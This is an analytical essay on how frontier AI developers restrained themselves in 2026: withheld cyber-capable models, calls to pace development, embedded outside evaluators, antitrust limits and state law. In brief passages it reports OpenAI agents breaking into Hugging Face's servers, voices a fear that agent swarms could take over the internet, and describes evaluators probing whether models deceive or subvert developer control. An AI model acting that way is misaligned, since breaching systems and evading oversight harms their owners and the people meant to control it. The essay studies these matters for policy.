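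This suggests that many businesses will not pay much extra for whatever additional safety the leading American developers offer, but it does not show that they are indifferent to safety. Running a downloaded model on its own computers may protect a company's data better than sending the data to a developer, though this is again safety for the customer. Strangers may benefit less, because anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use it.

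Downloadable models also compete with developers that restrain themselves, and a promise among the leading companies would not cover that competition. If all six frontier developers added an expensive safeguard, some customers could switch to a downloadable model rather than to a rival in the group. The developers would lose the most business where the cheaper model was nearly as good, and the least for work that only the best models could do.

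The committee chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure because they consider the models a security risk. Governments could use the same purchasing power to require every supplier to have safeguards that protect strangers, which would act as a flat reward for restraint. The Pentagon did the opposite when it made "any lawful use" a condition of doing business with it.

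## Withholding powerful models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms. A developer that withholds a model may lose much less, because it can sell the model later and may gain publicity or goodwill from officials in the meantime. Developers have withheld models since 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2's staged release

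OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Model Too Dangerous to Release* (2019) lists disinformation and spam among the fears.

MIT Technology Review reported that the version OpenAI released that day was only 8% of the full size. In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full model. One version was about a quarter of the full size, and a larger one followed in August. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, less than nine months after announcing it.

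By then, others had already replicated the complete model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so, and that two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it in August. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released. The danger may have been small, or the people who wanted to misuse the model may not have bothered with the weaker versions.

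OpenAI hoped that staged release and sharing models with research partners would together become a foundation of responsible publication, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. Some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 also staged their releases. This is modest evidence of a norm, though among researchers who had little to lose by waiting.

Keeping a model's weights private later became common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the most capable models have consistently been closed-weight. But a company that charges for access has a commercial reason to keep its weights private whatever its rivals do, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-2's successor in 2020. The spread of closed weights is therefore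 poor evidence that GPT-2's example persuaded anyone. Closing the weights is also a weaker restraint than withholding the model, since anyone who pays can still use it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

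Anthropic instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, and it invited other developers to help set industry standards.

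Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. An Anthropic executive told Fortune that the company now felt more confident in its safeguards. The safeguards block risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology and in most cases pass them to a weaker model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

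Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model, plus credits worth $100 million at the prices customers would have paid. Running the model for those credits probably cost Anthropic less than that.

### What rivals held back

OpenAI had its own restricted programme before Mythos Preview appeared, so it cannot have copied the idea from Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, offered security workers fewer refusals if they verified their identity. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for limited release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

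OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about how far to restrict access. A week after the Mythos announcement, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to give access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and considered its safeguards good enough to release its general models broadly.

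OpenAI followed that plan with GPT-5.5, releasing the model in late April and reserving only a variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it explained that the variant was meant to refuse less, not to be significantly more capable. OpenAI therefore gave up little by restricting the variant, because it could sell the underlying model to everybody.

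Google, a Glasswing partner, began restricting its own models in July. *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI* (Paganini, 2026) reported that only governments and trusted partners would get a model built to find and patch flaws. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Fairwind, Google's wider programme of this kind. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that vetted defenders also got first access to a new general model at the start of October.

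Google's closest parallel to the Mythos restriction came at the end of that month. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that the model topped an AI ranking but only cyber defenders could use it. By 10 November, Google had opened it to paying developers and businesses, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*.

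| Developer | Model with limited access | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, its most capable model | Nine weeks of general sales, and up to $100 million in credits |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of a model on general sale | Little |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model | General sales of that model |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, a top-ranked general model | About 12 days of general sales |

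All three companies now give defenders access that they deny to the public. This looks like a norm, but each company had its own reason to act, because their models became good at hacking within months of one another. They may have been responding mostly to that change rather than to each other, like the people in Weber's example who open their umbrellas at the same time because it is raining. Google moved last and could have been following either rival.

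Chinese open-weight developers did not show the same restraint. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### How long one company's restraint matters

Restricting a model delays wider access to its capabilities only until someone else offers a comparable model without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long that might take. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5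 to the general public a little over two weeks after the Mythos announcement, which gave the public some, but not all, of Mythos Preview's gain over the trend.

Downloadable (open-weight) models take longer to catch up. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best of them in cybersecurity, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). If open-weight developers were that far behind Mythos Preview, they would match it in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the older trend, and if they were six to seven months behind that trend instead, they would match it in about May or June 2027.

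Both dates are uncertain. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But the analysis *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests may understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that such progress had made the question of whether to restrict Mythos irrelevant. Uren is right that no company can keep these abilities from attackers for good. But Anthropic was trying to give defenders a head start, and half a year is long enough to fix a lot of software.

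Defenders seem to have used the time. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much money looking. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

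The head start ends when the least restrained developer releases. If five developers already sell a dangerous ability, a sixth protects almost nobody by withholding it, but if the other five are withholding it, the sixth's restraint keeps it off the market. The public benefit of restraint therefore rises with adoption. The payoff gap between withholding and releasing rises with adoption only if developers bear enough of the harm themselves.

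### Marketing and other private motives

Some people thought Anthropic was mainly advertising. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden". Later evidence gave the sceptics some support. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, whose podcast had made an alarmed video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on that question.

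Outsiders did get to test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Epoch AI concluded that the model was a real advance in building attacks, though its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. It also concluded that wide release would probably have forced companies to patch their software much faster. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 had seemed just as good because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

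The restriction was therefore more than hype, but it was still good publicity. Customers who hear an accurate warning that a model is dangerously capable also learn that it is capable. Anthropic could have been motivated by both safety and publicity, and the publicity would have made restraint commercially easier.

Anthropic had other private reasons too. It was discussing the model with US officials when it badly needed support in government. Any goodwill this earned didn't last. In June, the Trump administration ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not easily tell who was covered, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

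Limiting access also makes a model harder to copy. The day before the Mythos announcement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about Chinese competitors that extracted results from their models. Computing power may have mattered too, since a company short of chips loses less by not selling a model that needs many of them. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost partners $125 per million tokens (word fragments) of output. That price may mean the model was expensive to run, but prices also reflect what customers will pay. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned liability when announcing its programme.

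These motives affect the payoff gap differently. The rewards from saving chips and preventing copying stay the same however many companies hold back, while the reward from publicity probably shrinks as more do.

Avoiding blame is the only motive that could produce a tipping point. If only one company sells a model with a dangerous ability, investigators will know which company to look at after an attack. Suppose six developers could release such a model. General release brings in business worth 12 in total, which the companies that release share equally. They also share the blame for any attacks, through lawsuits and government penalties. A company that holds back gets neither the business nor the blame, but spends 2 on vetting its users. The table shows how much a company gains or loses by holding back instead of releasing.

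| Number of others holding back (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame of 18 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Total blame of 6 | −3 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −4 | −5 | −8 |

When the blame for releasing a model outweighs the business it brings, four developers committed to withholding their models can lead the other two to withhold theirs. When the business is worth more, each company that holds back makes release more tempting for the rest. The second row looks closer to the situation in 2026, because GPT-5.5's general release did not lead to a catastrophe that anyone could blame on OpenAI. One large attack traced to an unrestricted model could change that, though American courts might have little power over a Chinese developer.

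### Cryptographic findings in December 2026

Developers can also withhold what their models discover. In July 2026, however, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, but neither affected any system in use.

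Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI then reported more sensitive findings in a joint statement on 5 December. Each said it had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not share the weaknesses.

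The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither company announced a pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether every company that received such a request complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

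The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours care in disclosing such findings but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust cryptography only because experts keep trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

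Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her second point. But they have some of the world's strongest models, so others may need months longer. That delay could be valuable, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027. The case for a pause is strongest if thieves could get the results before everyone else has moved and adversaries aren't about to make the same discoveries anyway.

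Keeping the findings secret was easy for both companies. They could hardly sell a way to break encryption, and their own systems depend on encryption, so each had reason to stay quiet whatever the other did. Pausing the research would have been harder, because a company that stopped could miss the next weakness while a rival or a foreign government found it. The companies publicly committed to keeping the findings secret, but not to pausing the research.

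Some withholding may not be voluntary. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, mostly out of public view. So when a model is released late, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its developer chose to wait or the government made it wait.

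## The call to slow down in September 2026

Withholding a finished model delays its sale but not the work on its successor. On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival developers said this work should slow down too.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

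Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

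Altman made a milder call, saying that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)). A company can meet that standard while moving faster than it did the year before, and outsiders cannot know how fast it would otherwise have moved.

### Influence or a shared shock

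Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

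The companies were also under pressure from outside. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI's threat to humanity. With midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

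All four companies faced these pressures at once, so they might have reached similar positions without influencing one another. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which had begun to shift its position before Amodei published. Days earlier, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had written that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Altman had told Fortune in an interview on the Friday that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

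The essay is more likely to have influenced Musk, since he changed his public position within an hour of reading it, though an hour is hardly enough time to change a development plan.

The endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. A developer gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it does too, so a company that intended to keep racing would have had as much reason to endorse pacing as one that intended to slow down.

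The four leaders' public support for slowing down could still matter if their companies were in an assurance game and had each underestimated the others' willingness. A poll helped most groups to change in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, but the students knew exactly which choice the poll was about. The leaders had not said how much they would slow down or what they would do if a rival did not.

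### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposed three steps, of which a company could take only the first alone. Under the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

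Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The September proposal would make such outside access permanent and much wider.

An evaluator embedded in one company may make it easier for other companies to slow down, even though it does not slow that company down. Anthropic promises in its policy to match its rivals' protections if it has strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are careful. Suppose there are five such rivals, all careful, and Anthropic's chance of getting strong evidence about each one is 50% without embedded evaluators and 95% with them. If the chances are independent, its chance of getting strong evidence about all five is about 3% without embedded evaluators and 77% with them.

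| Rivals with embedded evaluators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of strong evidence about all five | 3% | 6% | 11% | 21% | 41% | 77% |

The first rival to admit evaluators raises the chance by about three percentage points, and the last raises it by nearly 37. This is one of the few proposals that clearly become more valuable as more companies adopt them. But most of that value goes to the companies that learn about a rival, while the company that admits the evaluators risks leaks and embarrassing findings. That company benefits only if others then restrain themselves, or if regulators and customers reward its openness.

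#### Who has evaluators, and what they can see

Anthropic moved first, saying on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

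Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. Accenture may meet this criterion, but it has more reason than METR to preserve a good relationship with Anthropic, because it is investing alongside Anthropic and helps clients use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

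OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). It chose four organisations, all experienced in studying AI models, and gave each a separate task.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the other two evaluators, METR and Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will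 report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

| Developer | Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like, for a team of six | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for a team of six | Four months, with restrictions on publication |
| OpenAI | METR | Records and versions of the model from one large training run | One run in the first phase |
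| OpenAI | Transluce | Internal alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a promise it made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

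In the accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because an auditor can be external and independent without having an employee's access. The accord spread the idea beyond Anthropic but gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet. The American chemical industry's code had a similar weakness, since companies could join it without promising much.

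Under one of OpenAI's restrictions, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

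On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at a group called Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Because Apollo had the right to describe its working conditions, the public learned about the problem before the pilot ended.

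Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot make its supervisors leave. The nuclear industry's inspectors also got much of their influence from a regulator that could shut down a plant, and METR has no such regulator behind it.

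METR's November reports suggest that it does more than repeat Anthropic's claims, despite their close ties. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

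### Limits agreed among competitors

Amodei's second step was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Unlike embedded evaluators, a speed limit could put a company at a serious disadvantage if its rivals ignored it. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which is how a player in an assurance game reasons.

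Under American antitrust law, each developer can slow down on its own, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law even if their purpose is safety. The law therefore discourages developers from committing to slow down on the condition that others do too. If AI restraint is a social dilemma, a developer that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The evidence of a shared shock could help the companies. If each had its own reason to support pacing, four similar statements do not show that they agreed to act together. The subscribers may also struggle to show harm if none of the companies slowed down.

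Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before addressing AI safety. These positions are compatible if Altman meant tests and monitoring, which OpenAI can do alone. They conflict over a shared limit on the speed of AI development, because a company that limits itself without an agreement cannot be sure its rivals will follow.

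Companies could also misuse a waiver, for instance by using safety meetings to discuss prices or delay a competitor's product. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Through guidance, regulators could tell companies which discussions are legally safe without protecting them from prosecution for the rest.

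David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, thought the companies should not need the government's help. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". That conclusion does not follow if the companies are in an assurance game, because a company can then sincerely want a joint slowdown and still have no reason to slow down alone. But the dare is a fair test of the promises that do not depend on rivals, including Altman's promise to admit evaluators, and of a leading company's willingness to give up part of its lead.

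Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected that a few firms would write the rules. His concern is plausible because large companies can afford requirements that would cripple a small one. Anthropic plans to spend $1 billion on evaluation, which comes to $200 million a year, or about 1.4% of the annual revenue Axios reported in February. A much smaller developer could not spend on that scale. Rules that applied only above a high level of capability would reduce this problem, but the leading companies might still have too much influence over where that level is set.

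Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. His opposition could matter more than the four endorsements if the other developers would slow down only when everyone did. In variation (a) of the six-developer example, if one developer refuses to restrain itself, the other five are indifferent between restraining and racing. President Trump had also pushed back against the calls to slow down, so a slowdown did not yet have government support.

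### What the American lead allows

Amodei's third step was coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Without it, he wrote, democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over their Chinese rivals. If they slowed more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

This tightly limits what the second step can achieve alone. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, close to Epoch AI's October estimate of the gap between the best closed and downloadable models in cybersecurity. If Chinese developers keep up today's pace while American ones work at three quarters of it, the lead lasts two years. At half the pace, it lasts one year. Either way, the American developers will have delayed their own progress by only six months when their rivals catch up, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

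The lead would last longer if Chinese developers also slowed down. They learn partly from American models, so a slower American industry would give them less to copy, and limits on chip exports might slow them further. If American developers worked at half speed and this reduced Chinese developers to three quarters of their current speed, the six-month lead would last two years, and the slowdown would delay American progress by one year over that time. This may be why Amodei wants to keep export controls while negotiating, although the controls could also make China less willing to cooperate.

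He ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The most feasible would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

These agreements also differ in how much each side would depend on the other. A government has its own reasons to stop people from making biological weapons, so it might keep the first agreement even if the other side broke it. A speed limit would be much more fragile. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, and compares such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles. His argument works if both sides slow down, but if only one does, even a small difference in speed could grow into a large gap. A secret training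 run may also be harder to detect than a missile.

There has been some progress on the easier kind of cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei praises the White House for steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps each side respond to an accident and requires neither to give up much, so it could work even in a social dilemma.

### From a pledge to a proposed law

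By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and, more generally, pace the frontier of AI.

Amodei says Anthropic has taken several first steps towards following this framework voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time. He still rejects a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

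A law would make the first three elements depend less on companies' goodwill and would stop a developer from replacing a demanding pledge with an easier one. It would help even more with the speed limits, because each developer would know that its American competitors faced the same limits, and none would need an antitrust waiver. But a national law would not restrain Chinese competitors.

Amodei still believes that competition for staff can spread good practices, as in his recruiting argument, but his support for a law implies that he does not rely on this race to the top to slow frontier AI development.

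### Whether anyone slowed

The best evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from METR, whose staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff did about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work.

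METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on an index of test results, was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Many of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been different. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. If these figures are right, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without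 that help.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason for secrecy if the goal is to pace AI development, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead.

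METR's findings do not show that Anthropic broke a promise. The assessment covered fewer than seven weeks after the essay, and most of the progress it measured came before the essay. The first step was also the only one Anthropic had committed to take on its own. But the findings contain no sign of a slowdown, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

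The first detailed outside report on a frontier developer's speed showed rivals that the company calling for pacing was accelerating. This is a problem for the theory that better information will help companies restrain themselves, because in an assurance game such news makes others less willing to slow down. Faster news similarly discouraged potential leaders in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment.

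On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on current models. Meeting the threshold puts two of the policy's promises about competitors into effect. Anthropic must now wait if it is clearly ahead, and match its rivals if it has strong evidence that they are all careful.

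OpenAI was accelerating too. On 22 November, it published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they have not seen. From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The loss measures only one part of the models' development, so this does not mean they were becoming useful seven times faster. Much of the improvement came before September. But publishing the record gave rivals and regulators a way to check for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

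Companies kept releasing new models after the endorsements. Google began releasing Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October and Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. But release dates are poor evidence of the pace of research, because companies may have finished most of the work on these models before September. A developer could also slow down by improving each model less rather than releasing fewer models.

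OpenAI's decision to postpone its share offering was more substantial than an endorsement, because a public company can raise money from many more investors and its employees can sell their shares more easily. Altman said OpenAI could do its safety work better as a private company, with less pressure from shareholders. But delaying an offering does not by itself delay a model, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. Anthropic continued preparing to sell its own shares.

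Both companies also gave something up by accepting embedded evaluators. They took on some risk of leaks, and Anthropic accepted a public finding that its August statement had understated its speed. Neither company has announced that it delayed a training run because of the September agreement. If one announced a delay, its evaluators could confirm it without revealing how the model worked, which would give rivals better evidence than another endorsement.

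## Legal duties in California and the European Union

A developer cannot cancel a legal duty, unlike the promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September, which they could still withdraw with some embarrassment. By the end of 2026, two sets of rules for frontier developers were in force. California's SB 53 took effect in January, and in August the European Union gained the power to enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models.

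### What California requires

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

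The law requires a company's framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and security, but it sets no level of safety and lets the company decide what to promise on each subject. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and said it wanted their reporting to be more consistent. Karnofsky had hoped for roughly this path, in which voluntary policies gave lawmakers something to copy.

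Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

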